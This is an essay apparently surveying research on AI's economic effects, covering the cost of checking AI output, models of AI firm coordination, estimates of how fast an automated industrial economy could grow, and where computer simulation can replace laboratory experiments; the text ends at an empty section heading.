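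### Checking as the new bottleneck

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) expects the need to check AI's output to keep its effect on productivity below that of computers. He points out that a spreadsheet does its arithmetic correctly even when its inputs are bad, whereas AI can produce a draft that looks right but is wrong. Whoever is responsible for the result has to check it, which requires much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. The gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking, and it can be negative.

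Frey contrasts two experiments. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%, in work where answers were standard and easy to judge. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI. The second experiment used tools from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones, since the company's developers gained substantially by 2026. The small gains in the company's older code still fit Frey's point that AI helps less where mistakes are hard to spot.

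Firms can redesign checking too. Programmers can write automated tests once and run them on every later version with little effort. A more thorough method is formal proof, in which a person states exactly what a program must do, AI writes a proof that the program does it, and a small checking program verifies each step of the proof. People then need to review the statement, which may be much shorter than the code. A second AI system can also review the work of the first, as happens at the company.

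Frey accepts that AI can speed up work where errors do little harm and results are easy to test, so the disagreement is about how much work firms can make testable. In his example of a failure, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion with invented citations, which opposing lawyers discovered. A simple program could check whether a cited case exists, but not whether the legal argument is any good. Tests and proofs have the same weakness in software, because a program can meet its specification when the specification is wrong.

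The evidence on AI review is mixed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, and its results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more code. These results do not prove that AI review fails, since teams with the longest queues may be the most eager to adopt it. But 89% of developers check whether AI's comments are valid, so AI review also adds some checking.

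AI reviewers can also miss problems with a piece of work as a whole. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Ethan Mollick used AI critics and fact-checkers on projects made with Claude Fable 5.2. The reviewers found errors and proposed corrections but did not assess overall length, repetition or appeal, so Mollick had to judge those himself.

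Checking is probably easiest to redesign in software, because many tests take only seconds. Scientists have a harder problem when AI gives them hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them.

### Competence and coordination

If AI agents could organise and check their own work, a new firm might need no human reviewers. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *Organizing Intelligence* that AI's economic effects depend on two thresholds. The first is for competence, meaning skill at particular tasks such as coding or writing, and AI crosses it when it outperforms every person at those tasks. The second is for coordination, meaning how well agents work together, and AI crosses it when a larger firm always produces more per worker.

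The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate this with a formula for output per worker in a firm of m workers, human or AI. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\frac{F}{m}=L\,e^{\frac{7}{4}\cdot\frac{m}{1+m}}\,(1+m)^{c-1}$$

L is the firm's competence and c is its members' average coordination. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. When c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more effort on coordination. Output per worker is then highest at

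$$m^*=\frac{7/4}{1-c}-1$$

The best size is 6 workers when c is 0.75, the value for most people in the example. It is between 16 and 17 when c is 0.9, and 174 when c is 0.99. There is no best size once c reaches 1. Greater competence raises output at every size but does not change the best size.

As c rises past 1, larger firms switch from producing less per agent than smaller firms to producing more, but their advantage grows gradually and is still modest just above 1. If c is 0.9, a firm of 10,000 agents produces about 36% less per agent than a firm of 100. If c is 1.1, it produces about 1.6 times as much per agent.

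Below the coordination threshold, a human team can outperform an AI system that is better than any single member of the team. In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse scores. Each has a competence of only 1.8 when working alone, because the weaker skill limits the result. An equal mix of coders and writers has a competence of 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both tasks and coordinated no better than the humans would beat either person alone but not the mixed team. More copies of the AI would not close the gap in competence, because they all have the same weaknesses.

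Imas and colleagues think this helps explain why very capable AI has had limited economic effects so far. They cite tests in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, often because agents lost information when handing over work or did not verify it properly. Those tests date from 2025, so they may understate what current agents can do. In the model, more competent AI tends to change employment gradually within mixed firms, while better coordination could let mostly-AI firms suddenly displace human ones. Imas expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

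The model offers scenarios, not forecasts, and the paper calls its formula a little "ad hoc". The model is also of little use for studying bottlenecks outside the workforce, because agents are the only input in the example. A firm with c above 1 can make up for any weakness by adding more agents. That might be roughly true of a software firm with plenty of computing power, but not of a drug company running clinical trials.

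## How fast an automated economy could grow with redesigned production

If AI systems and robots could do every job, workers would stop being scarce. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories, machines and power stations could produce more of themselves. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that speed in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series published in 2026. He estimates it first with today's production methods, then with methods redesigned for an economy without human workers. The difference between the two estimates shows how much redesign could add.

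### What each industry needs from the others

The estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used them in 1945 to project American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries. Companion tables show how much equipment and building space each industry has and how fast they wear out.

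Take an economy that makes a single all-purpose good. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.4 units as materials and requires 0.8 units of equipment, a tenth of which wears out every year. After materials and replacements, 1 − 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.52 units are left over. If all of that becomes new equipment, the economy grows at 0.52/0.8 = 0.65 a year. With many industries the same balance is

$$x=Ax+Dx+gBx$$

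Here x lists the output of each industry, A is the materials it uses up, D is the equipment it has to replace, and B is all the equipment it needs. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. These rates are annual and compound continuously, so the doubling time in years is 0.69/g.

Each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so σ is zero. This assumption is stricter than Jones and Tonetti's, but growth is far faster than in most of their simulations. This economy can make more of every input, including workers, so a shortage of steel, for example, slows it down but never caps output.

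The calculation therefore assumes that robots do all physical work, computers do all cognitive work, and regulation does not interfere. Binder, commenting as djbinder, adds that he assumes the research needed to create such workers is already done. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect physical tasks to be automated later than cognitive ones, partly because data on how people do physical tasks are expensive to collect.

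In *The AI Industrial Explosion*'s model, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. The paper puts the maximum growth rate at 0.79 a year with current methods and plants running day and night except for maintenance. Costlier mining and energy reduce it to 0.70, and construction delays to 0.59, which is a doubling every 14 months. If people consume part of the output, as a standard model of saving suggests they would, the rate falls to 0.32 and doubling takes a little over two years.

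In Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, so doubling takes 18 months instead of 10 or 11. Binder says this would not affect growth significantly. The slowdown is significant, though growth would still be extraordinary.

### Redesigning production for cheap labour

Current production methods are a poor fit for an economy of robots, because firms chose them when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Once labour is abundant, equipment and buildings become the scarce input, so redesign means finding techniques that need less of them. Binder considers four changes that use existing technology, and then allows industries to return to older techniques.

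His starting point is 0.68 a year. This includes a separate construction delay for each type of building and equipment, assuming that AI shortens building times to the fastest yet demonstrated and that permits take no time. It leaves out the extra costs of mining and energy.

The first change is to drop whatever exists only for human workers. Offices are the largest saving, followed by services such as payroll and personnel management, with smaller savings from drivers' cabs, locker rooms and car parks. This raises growth to 0.88 a year. Binder is most confident about this change, and it is redesign in the strict sense because the new technique needs no office. Some details are rough, such as his guess that factories and vehicles would each cost 10% less without comforts for people.

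The second is to bring every factory closer to the best. Within a typical manufacturing industry, plants near the top get 40 to 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of that gap to things AI could supply, such as better management, and the rest to differences in location, prices and measurement. He assigns half of the resulting gain of about 12% to saving labour, which hardly helps when labour is already cheap, so the effect on growth is modest.

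Shorter-lived equipment could raise growth more. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, while another does the same work but costs $60 and lasts five. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs $6.50 a year and the short-lived one $13.90. If the economy doubles every year, money tied up in a machine could have doubled too, so the appropriate interest rate is about 100%. The durable machine then costs $100 a year and the short-lived one $62. The durable machine's extra years are worth little because the economy would be many times larger by then.

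How far engineers could take this is uncertain. Foundations still have to support their loads, and cables still have to carry their current. Binder's upper estimates for each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements. If those estimates were achieved, they would by themselves raise growth from 0.68 to slightly less than 0.85, and about half of the gain would come from cheaper buildings.

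The fourth change is to use more labour and less equipment in every industry. Binder estimates that machine labour would cost about 8% of current wages and uses the CES formula to calculate how firms would respond. In his central case, half of industries cut equipment per unit of output by more than 50%. He warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously, because the estimates of σ come from small differences in wages.

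### Old techniques as a source of new ones

The last source of gains relies on techniques that firms have actually used rather than on the CES formula. Binder calculates that if labour had been free, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's. Manufacturers have since replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed to make each tonne of steel. A labour-intensive steel mill from 1947 would therefore suit an economy with plenty of robots but too few other machines.

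Binder uses a computer to choose the cheapest recipe for each product from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He found 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare with at least some of the earlier years. An industry that adopts a 1972 recipe has to adopt all of it, including 1972 construction methods and law firms, but it uses robots and computers from 2017. Much of the heavy industry uses recipes from the oldest tables, and most of the machinery is made with recipes from the 1987 table.

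| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017 | 0.68 | 12.2 |
| Without what exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| All four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 |
| No human-only inputs, plus older techniques for goods measured in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| Older techniques for all 97 industries, no human-only inputs, best plants and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 |

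(The last row leaves out the CES calculation, because the older techniques already capture the shift towards labour.)

Redesign in this exercise multiplies the growth rate by up to 2.7. Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2 a year. The 1.12 in the fourth row has the firmest support, because it is based on comparing goods such as electricity and metals by the kilowatt-hour or the tonne. The figures in the last row also depend on comparing machinery by inflation-adjusted sales value, a much less reliable way to tell whether two products are equivalent.

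Factories have run these techniques at full scale, which is an important advantage over the menu of techniques in Jones's theory. But the number of past techniques is limited, and Binder thinks existing and past methods cannot push the growth rate much higher than this, so going further would require new technology.

### Why delays weaken the gains

Builders need time to turn steel and concrete into a working factory, and that time becomes more costly as growth accelerates. Let a be the amount of new capital that a unit of working capital can produce in a year, and T the delay before it starts to work. New capital today comes from what the smaller economy produced T years ago, so

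$$\frac{dK(t)}{dt}=a\,K(t-T)$$

If K grows at a steady rate g, the capital in use T years ago was smaller by a factor of $e^{-gT}$. The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

$$g=a\,e^{-gT}$$

Since g appears on both sides, faster growth increases the penalty for waiting. The table shows the solutions.

| a | No delay | Delay of 0.1 years | Delay of 0.5 years | Delay of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
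| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.67 | 2.65 | 1.10 |

With a half-year delay, a redesign that doubles what each machine can produce raises growth by about 60%, from 0.70 to 1.13. With a two-year delay, making machines ten times as productive raises growth only from 0.43 to 1.10. Cutting that delay to half a year would then raise growth more than another tenfold increase in productivity.

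Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, though factories more usually take one to two years. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders use some of the materials only near the end. Robots could shorten construction by working through the night and assembling more parts in advance, but they would still have to wait for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure.

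### Energy and the limits of one redesign

The rates of 1 to 2 a year also assume today's mix of fuels. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would severely damage the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with current solar technology would cancel much of the benefit of redesign.

A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy needed to build it. An economy that depends on that system cannot grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time of 1.6 years for electricity if solar panels replace fossil fuels, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. Accounting for everything else the economy needs lowers the limit to 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 with today's fuels. These last two limits leave out construction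 delays and inputs that only humans can provide.

Binder proposes redesigning the solar panel. Most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive outdoors for about 25 years. His panel only has to last a year, so it can be a plastic film of about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would roll out and staple to the ground. Batteries made largely from iron ore would store power for the night. With 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the whole system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the time needed to make and move materials, he estimates that the system could double in ten days to a month.

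This calculation is for a system that nobody has built. Its light-absorbing material is not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have run one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year. But the result does not depend on one exotic component, since most of the saving comes from using much less material. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of several and the system would still easily beat current panels.

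The gain for the whole economy would be far smaller than the gain in energy. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five or six months. Steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Binder expects mining and smelting to speed up without much difficulty, but he leaves open whether makers of robots, vehicles and chips could, because they depend on much longer supply chains. An economy that doubled every few weeks would need similar redesigns in all those industries.

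### Getting from today's economy to the fast one

The growth rates above apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, unlike the present one. In the fastest-growing mix with current methods, construction accounts for about 20% of output instead of the present 5%, and machinery for 17% instead of 1%. Most of today's output is consumer goods and services, which can't be used to build a steel mill.

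Binder modelled the transition using 71 broad industries and assuming current production methods. He treats electricity as the best single indicator of the economy's size, because everything needs it and adding power stations is slow. Even if people kept their consumption at its current level and reinvested all other output, electricity generation could not double in the first two years after full automation. His more realistic estimate is about four years for the first doubling and two for the next. If half of output is reinvested and construction delays last half a year, the two doublings take 4.3 and 2.3 years.

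Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and houses don't work well as factories. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, because making them takes much less of the economy's capacity than supplying their energy and materials.

Electricity would therefore grow about 19% a year during the first doubling, well below the headline rate. Redesigned methods should shorten the transition, because each new factory would need less equipment. It is unclear by how much, because Binder calculated the effect of redesign only for an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Builders would also have to learn the new methods during the same few years.

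### Whether a fast-growing part can leave the rest behind

Fast growth may not require automating everything. A common argument for slow growth is that if AI automates a share X of the economy and the rest stays fixed, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − X), so automating 80% would multiply output by no more than five. That formula treats the economy as a single process whose parts must all grow in step.

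Some who expect faster growth describe the economy as a graph instead, with industries as points and purchases as lines between them. A group of industries can then expand on its own if it buys little from industries that aren't growing. During the industrial revolution, factories multiplied without farms having to multiply at the same rate, although better farm machinery had to free workers from farming. Automated mines could supply automated steelworks, which could supply the makers of mining machines. This group would grow even if nobody automated medicine or sped up house building in San Francisco, and it could buy the few things it couldn't make, such as chips.

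The reply is that industries depend on each other too much for a small group to separate from the rest. Nearly every product's supply chain leads within a few steps to steel, concrete and copper wire, and each of those depends on a long list of other products. A self-sufficient industrial base in the Australian outback would have to make almost all of them about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. It would need to be as large as a big country's economy, and by then it would contain most kinds of industry, so bottlenecks within it would matter as much as they do now.

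Input-output tables help to settle this because they count all these indirect purchases. They support the first argument: the fastest-growing mix leaves out consumer industries almost entirely, so slow progress in them does little harm. Binder concludes that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't affect how fast the industrial part can grow. But the tables also support the reply, because the industrial part still needs construction, metals, machinery, electronics, energy and hundreds of smaller inputs, and a slow industry among these holds back the whole group.

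Chipmaking is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought its complexity and long lead times made this very plausible, though perhaps not until the fourth doubling. djbinder replies that chip factories make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so it could offset the long lead times by building more of them early, though he says he has not studied the question in detail. His argument works for the cost of chipmaking, but it does not show that a large chip industry could quickly get the specialised machines and materials it would need.

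The fast-growing group may still need people for some tasks. Binder argues that if people have to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before running out of workers. That is right if the displaced workers can learn the task. But twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings, which would take about four or five years at the economy's maximum growth rate. Binder forecasts that AI will have taken over the remaining tasks by then, but does not derive this from the model.

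### Which work growth cannot do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates work by whether growth requires it. A type of work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only when the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit also grows without limit. Likely examples include energy production, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while both its amount and the value of an extra unit stay limited. He suggests hospitality, crafts and customer support, and perhaps academic economics, as examples.

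Under this definition, every task in the CES formula is a bottleneck, even when σ is above 1 and output has no ceiling, because an extra unit of a task becomes ever more valuable if the amount of that task stays fixed while everything else grows. Modeling supplementary work requires a different kind of formula, such as one that adds the value of concerts to the value of manufactured goods. Jones and Tonetti's model therefore has no supplementary work.

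Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing and that computing power grows without limit. He shows that the economy then eventually automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. In simplified form, output becomes

$$Y=A(Q+H)+N$$

where Q is computing power, H is the labour of people who compete with AI, measured by the computing power it would take to replace them, and N is the value of the supplementary work that people keep. A converts computing power into output. Before automation, a shortage of people could hold back the whole product. Now the terms add up, so output grows at the same rate as computing power in the long run even if H and N never change.

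This gives the graph argument a firmer basis, since a sector can stay slow forever without slowing the total. But it provides no timetable, because the growth of computing power is an assumption and the results describe only the distant future. Even when AI also automates science, growth in the model follows computing power and never becomes infinite. The input-output tables address questions like how quickly anyone could build that many computers.

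### Physical output and GDP

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and that such an explosion can produce explosive economic growth in a textbook model. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would make people about twice as rich in 15 years. They have bet that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% every year through 2033.

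They list five assumptions that double-digit growth requires, all of which would have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

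Binder assumes the first but disputes the need for the last, since his calculation involves no new research. An economy that can manufacture its own workers grows by building more of them. His argument on this point is strong, at least for physical output.

The assumption about spending matters most for how much GDP growth differs from growth in physical output. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by spending. If automated goods double every year and make up half of spending, they add about 0.35 to annual GDP growth in log terms. If they make up 5% of spending, they add only about 0.035, or roughly 3.5% a year, even though output of those goods still doubles every year.

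Spending can shift quickly away from automated goods as they become abundant. Suppose they start at half of all spending, the supply of everything else stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.3. The automated share of spending then falls to 17% after the quantity of automated goods doubles once, 4% after it doubles twice, and less than 1% after three doublings. If σ were 0.75, the share after three doublings would still be a third. The first case is an extremely fast version of Baumol's cost disease, and Moll and Imas give several reasons to expect something like it. People may want services from other people, some jobs may be too messy to automate, and some physical inputs may remain scarce.

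Binder measures output in physical terms rather than as GDP. He argues that prices would change too much for GDP to mean much, and that military power and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds. Physical output is a fair measure for studying power and abundance, but a yearly doubling of it in his model is not a forecast of 100% GDP growth.

GDP might still grow very fast for a while, because it includes investment. The industrial economy in the model mainly makes machines for other businesses, so if those businesses keep buying, the share of spending on automated goods need not collapse. Binder expects them to keep buying, because companies and countries that reinvested less would fall behind their rivals. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would still double every 20 months. But this could fail at the third assumption on Moll and Imas's list. Firms build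 factories to sell what they make, and they may stop long before the physical limit if they doubt that customers will want 16 times as many goods.

The two sides are also talking about different dates. Binder says nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and his growth rates apply only afterwards. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. If full automation came in 2036, electricity generation would first double in about 2040 on Binder's figures, by which time most of the period that Moll and Imas discuss would already be over.

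## When simulation can replace experiments

Binder's fastest growth rates already rely on all the techniques that industry knows, so faster growth would require research. In many sciences, experiments are the slow step. Replacing an experiment with a computer simulation that gave the same answer would be redesign in the strict sense, because researchers would no longer need the experiment at all. This has worked in some fields but not yet in others.

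### What a simulation needs

A simulation can stand in for an experiment if three conditions hold:

- Scientists know the equations that govern the system and can afford to solve them, or they have enough past results for a computer to learn the pattern.
- They can validate the simulation, which means comparing its predictions with real results that nobody used to build it.
- The new question resembles the ones in the validation. A simulation that works for a thousand similar cases may fail on a different kind of case without any warning.

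Even a good simulation is sometimes wrong, so the cost of a mistake matters too. Suppose a simulation errs with probability p, acting on a wrong answer costs L, and an experiment that would catch the error costs C. Skipping the experiment pays when

$$pL<C$$

If a test costs $100,000 and choosing a poor early design would lose $1 million, an engineer can reasonably skip the test when the simulation's error rate is below 10%. If a mistake in the final design would cost $1 billion, skipping the same test makes sense only when the error rate is below 0.01%. Simulation therefore tends to replace early tests long before final ones.

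AI can also reduce the need for slow experiments without replacing them. It can choose better experiments, so that each discovery takes fewer of them, or help invent faster ways to measure results. Both approaches still depend on a laboratory, but they don't require predicting the result correctly in advance.

### Protein structures

Protein structure is probably the best example in biology of computation replacing experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape with X-rays or electron microscopes can take months or years. Physicists know the equations for the atoms, but simulating a whole fold with them usually takes too much computing. Google DeepMind instead trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive since 1971.

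The field also had an unusually good way to test its predictions. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with an experiment. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories have measured.

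AlphaFold has not eliminated the need for experiments. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with X-ray data and found that even confident predictions sometimes had a section in the wrong orientation or errors in local detail. Such errors hardly matter to a biologist who wants a rough idea of what a protein does, but they can ruin the design of a drug that must fit a small pocket. Laboratories also study how proteins move and change shape when other molecules attach to them. They often start from AlphaFold's prediction, which makes the measurement quicker.

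Knowing a protein's shape is also only one step towards a drug. The economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) uses AlphaFold as an example of an enormous gain in a narrow set of tasks that did not by itself speed up drug design as a whole very much.

### Wings and warheads

Aircraft designers have had the equations for airflow since the nineteenth century. Computers still cannot solve them in full for a whole aircraft because the air contains too many small eddies. Engineers therefore use approximations and check them in wind tunnels. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009.

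The approximations work well when air flows smoothly along the wing, as in cruising flight, but are much less reliable when the flow breaks away from the surface, as it does near a stall. Manufacturers still test those conditions in wind tunnels and still fly the finished aircraft before selling it. Simulation therefore replaced most early comparisons between wings, where a mistake does little harm, but few of the final checks.

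With nuclear weapons, simulation replaced the final test as well. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992 and then stopped. Since then, weapons scientists have relied on supercomputer models, which they check against the records of those tests and against new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

They also changed the question. Before 1992 they often wanted to know whether a new design would work, and afterwards mainly whether an old design still worked as its materials aged. American policy has been to refurbish warheads using nuclear components based on previously tested designs. This keeps most questions within the range where the simulations have been validated, but it also means giving up designs whose performance the simulations can't reliably predict.

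The same community of scientists has had less success outside that range. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers compress a pellet of hydrogen until it fuses. Ignition occurs when the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered. Simulations led the scientists to expect ignition by 2012, but they achieved it in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments.

### Choosing better experiments

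A prediction too unreliable to replace an experiment can still help researchers choose which experiment to run. In a talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. Opening a door takes effort, and most have nothing useful behind them. Better guesses about which doors to try would save a lot of work even if many guesses were wrong.

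Designing protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, is a good example. It is an early step towards some drugs and used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports that the company's AI models designed binders against 15 targets and succeeded with 14. In laboratory tests, between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound to their targets.

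If a share p of designs work and they succeed independently, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 22% of designs work, a laboratory has to test about 12 for a 95% chance of at least one success. If 35% work, it has to test 7, and if only one in a thousand works, about 3,000. These numbers assume that each design's success is independent of the others', but in practice all the designs for a difficult target can fail, as they did for one of the 15 targets.

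Choosing better in this way can greatly reduce the number of experiments, but never to zero. Faster simulation can also increase the demand for laboratory work. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude sped up more than 30 models of biological molecules about fourfold on average, in just under four weeks. At the same time, the company announced a design contest with funding for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs.

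### Models of whole cells

A reliable simulation of a human cell would be far more valuable than a simulation of one protein. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs. No laboratory could switch every pair on or off and record what happens, let alone repeat this in every type of cell.

Nobody has a usable set of equations for a whole cell, so researchers have tried to learn its behaviour from data. They train large "foundation models" on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells, then use the models to predict how altering a particular gene (a "perturbation") would change that activity.

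*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. One test used data on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes that biologists had made more active. The models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used to predict the effects for the other half.

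A simple way to predict the effect of activating two genes together is to add their separate effects. If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and activating gene B raises it by 1, this method predicts an increase of 3 for both together. It cannot predict any interaction between A and B, such as one gene cancelling the other's effect. None of the seven models beat the simple methods, which is a serious failure because interactions are the main reason to simulate pairs.

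Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working independently at Pfizer, reported a similar result in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, where their simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods. *Systema* tested three established methods on ten datasets, and averages performed about as well. One of these averages was the mean activity across all altered cells, whichever gene had been altered. It can score well because many alterations affect cells in similar ways, for example by putting them under stress. A model can learn that common response without learning what any particular gene does.

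Later work has made these results less clear-cut but has not overturned them. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports another simple method that does at least as well as deep models on four datasets, in the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. In contrast, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes several newer benchmarks in which researchers looked for measures on which foundation models do better, and found some. It concludes that "the jury is still out".

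The right measure depends on what the user needs. A drug company may care only about which 20 genes respond most strongly, while an overall score averages over thousands of genes that barely change. But a model that does well on one measure and poorly on another cannot yet replace the experiment, because the user would have to know in advance which of its predictions to trust.

None of this proves that simulating a cell is impossible. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, another review, concludes that the negative results show only that size and pretraining alone are not enough for the tasks tested. AlphaFold had a large archive of shapes from many kinds of protein, and most of its targets had one main shape. By contrast, a cell's response to a change depends on the cell's type, its surroundings and the time since the change, and the available data cover only a small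 part of those combinations.

Faster measurement may eventually fill the gap. Much of the data comes from Perturb-seq, a technique introduced in 2016 that alters different genes in different cells of the same sample and measures gene activity in each cell. By 2022 biologists had used it to reduce the activity of nearly 10,000 genes, one at a time, across more than 2.5 million cells. AI that helped invent more techniques like this could improve cell simulation more than training a larger model on the existing data would, though the cells would still need time to grow and respond.

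### Tests on animals

A simulation does not have to be perfect to replace a test that is itself poor. Drug developers test on animals to predict effects in people, and sometimes the prediction is badly wrong. In 2006 the antibody TGN1412 caused organ failure in six volunteers at a dose about 500 times smaller than the one that had appeared safe in animals.

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs made from copies of a single antibody. The agency aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. The plan relies on computer models of how a drug behaves in the body, tests on human cells and miniature organs, and safety data from people who have taken the drug in other countries.

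The changes since then have been narrower than the plan. In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would let developers of many antibodies skip the usual six-month monkey studies if shorter studies and other evidence raise no concern. Much of this saving comes from dropping a test that added little information, which is also a way of redesigning research but requires no simulation.

Miniature organs are the best-known alternative. They let researchers measure a drug's effects on living human cells without a complete model of the cell. The company Emulate tested its liver chip, a small device lined with human liver cells, on 27 drugs whose effects in people were already known. The chip detected 87% of the harmful drugs and gave no false alarms. This is promising, especially as animal tests had missed the danger of many of these drugs, but 27 drugs are too few to show how often the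 chip would fail on new drugs.

Full replacement can be slow even when the alternative works. For decades, manufacturers injected rabbits with samples of medicines to check for contaminants that cause fever. Europe's official drug standards added a test using human blood cells in 2010 but kept the rabbit test until 2025. Regulators need comparisons of the old and new tests, and AI can plan those comparisons much faster than laboratories can run them.

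### Hypotheses that nobody has tested

If AI speeds up thinking more than experiments, untested ideas should pile up, and there is now some evidence that they do. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing.

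A scientist who saved seven hours of a 40-hour week and spread them evenly over the same mix of work could do about 21% more of everything. The backlog suggests that the work does not expand evenly, because experiments and checking speed up less than the rest. As Codreanu told Gamble in an interview, discovery is still constrained by tasks that "AI may not yet be very good at".

These are scientists' own estimates. A longer backlog is also not necessarily a bad sign, because a laboratory with 100 hypotheses and time to test ten can choose better ones than a laboratory with only ten. It gains if AI can rank the hypotheses and not just produce them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

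Records of how scientists use AI fit the same pattern. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an Anthropic study, reports that gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but only about 12% of the research sessions with Claude. The gap is largest where someone has to collect the data physically. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists also went back to clarify, check or revise the AI's work after about a third of their requests.

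### How far the remaining tasks hold back research

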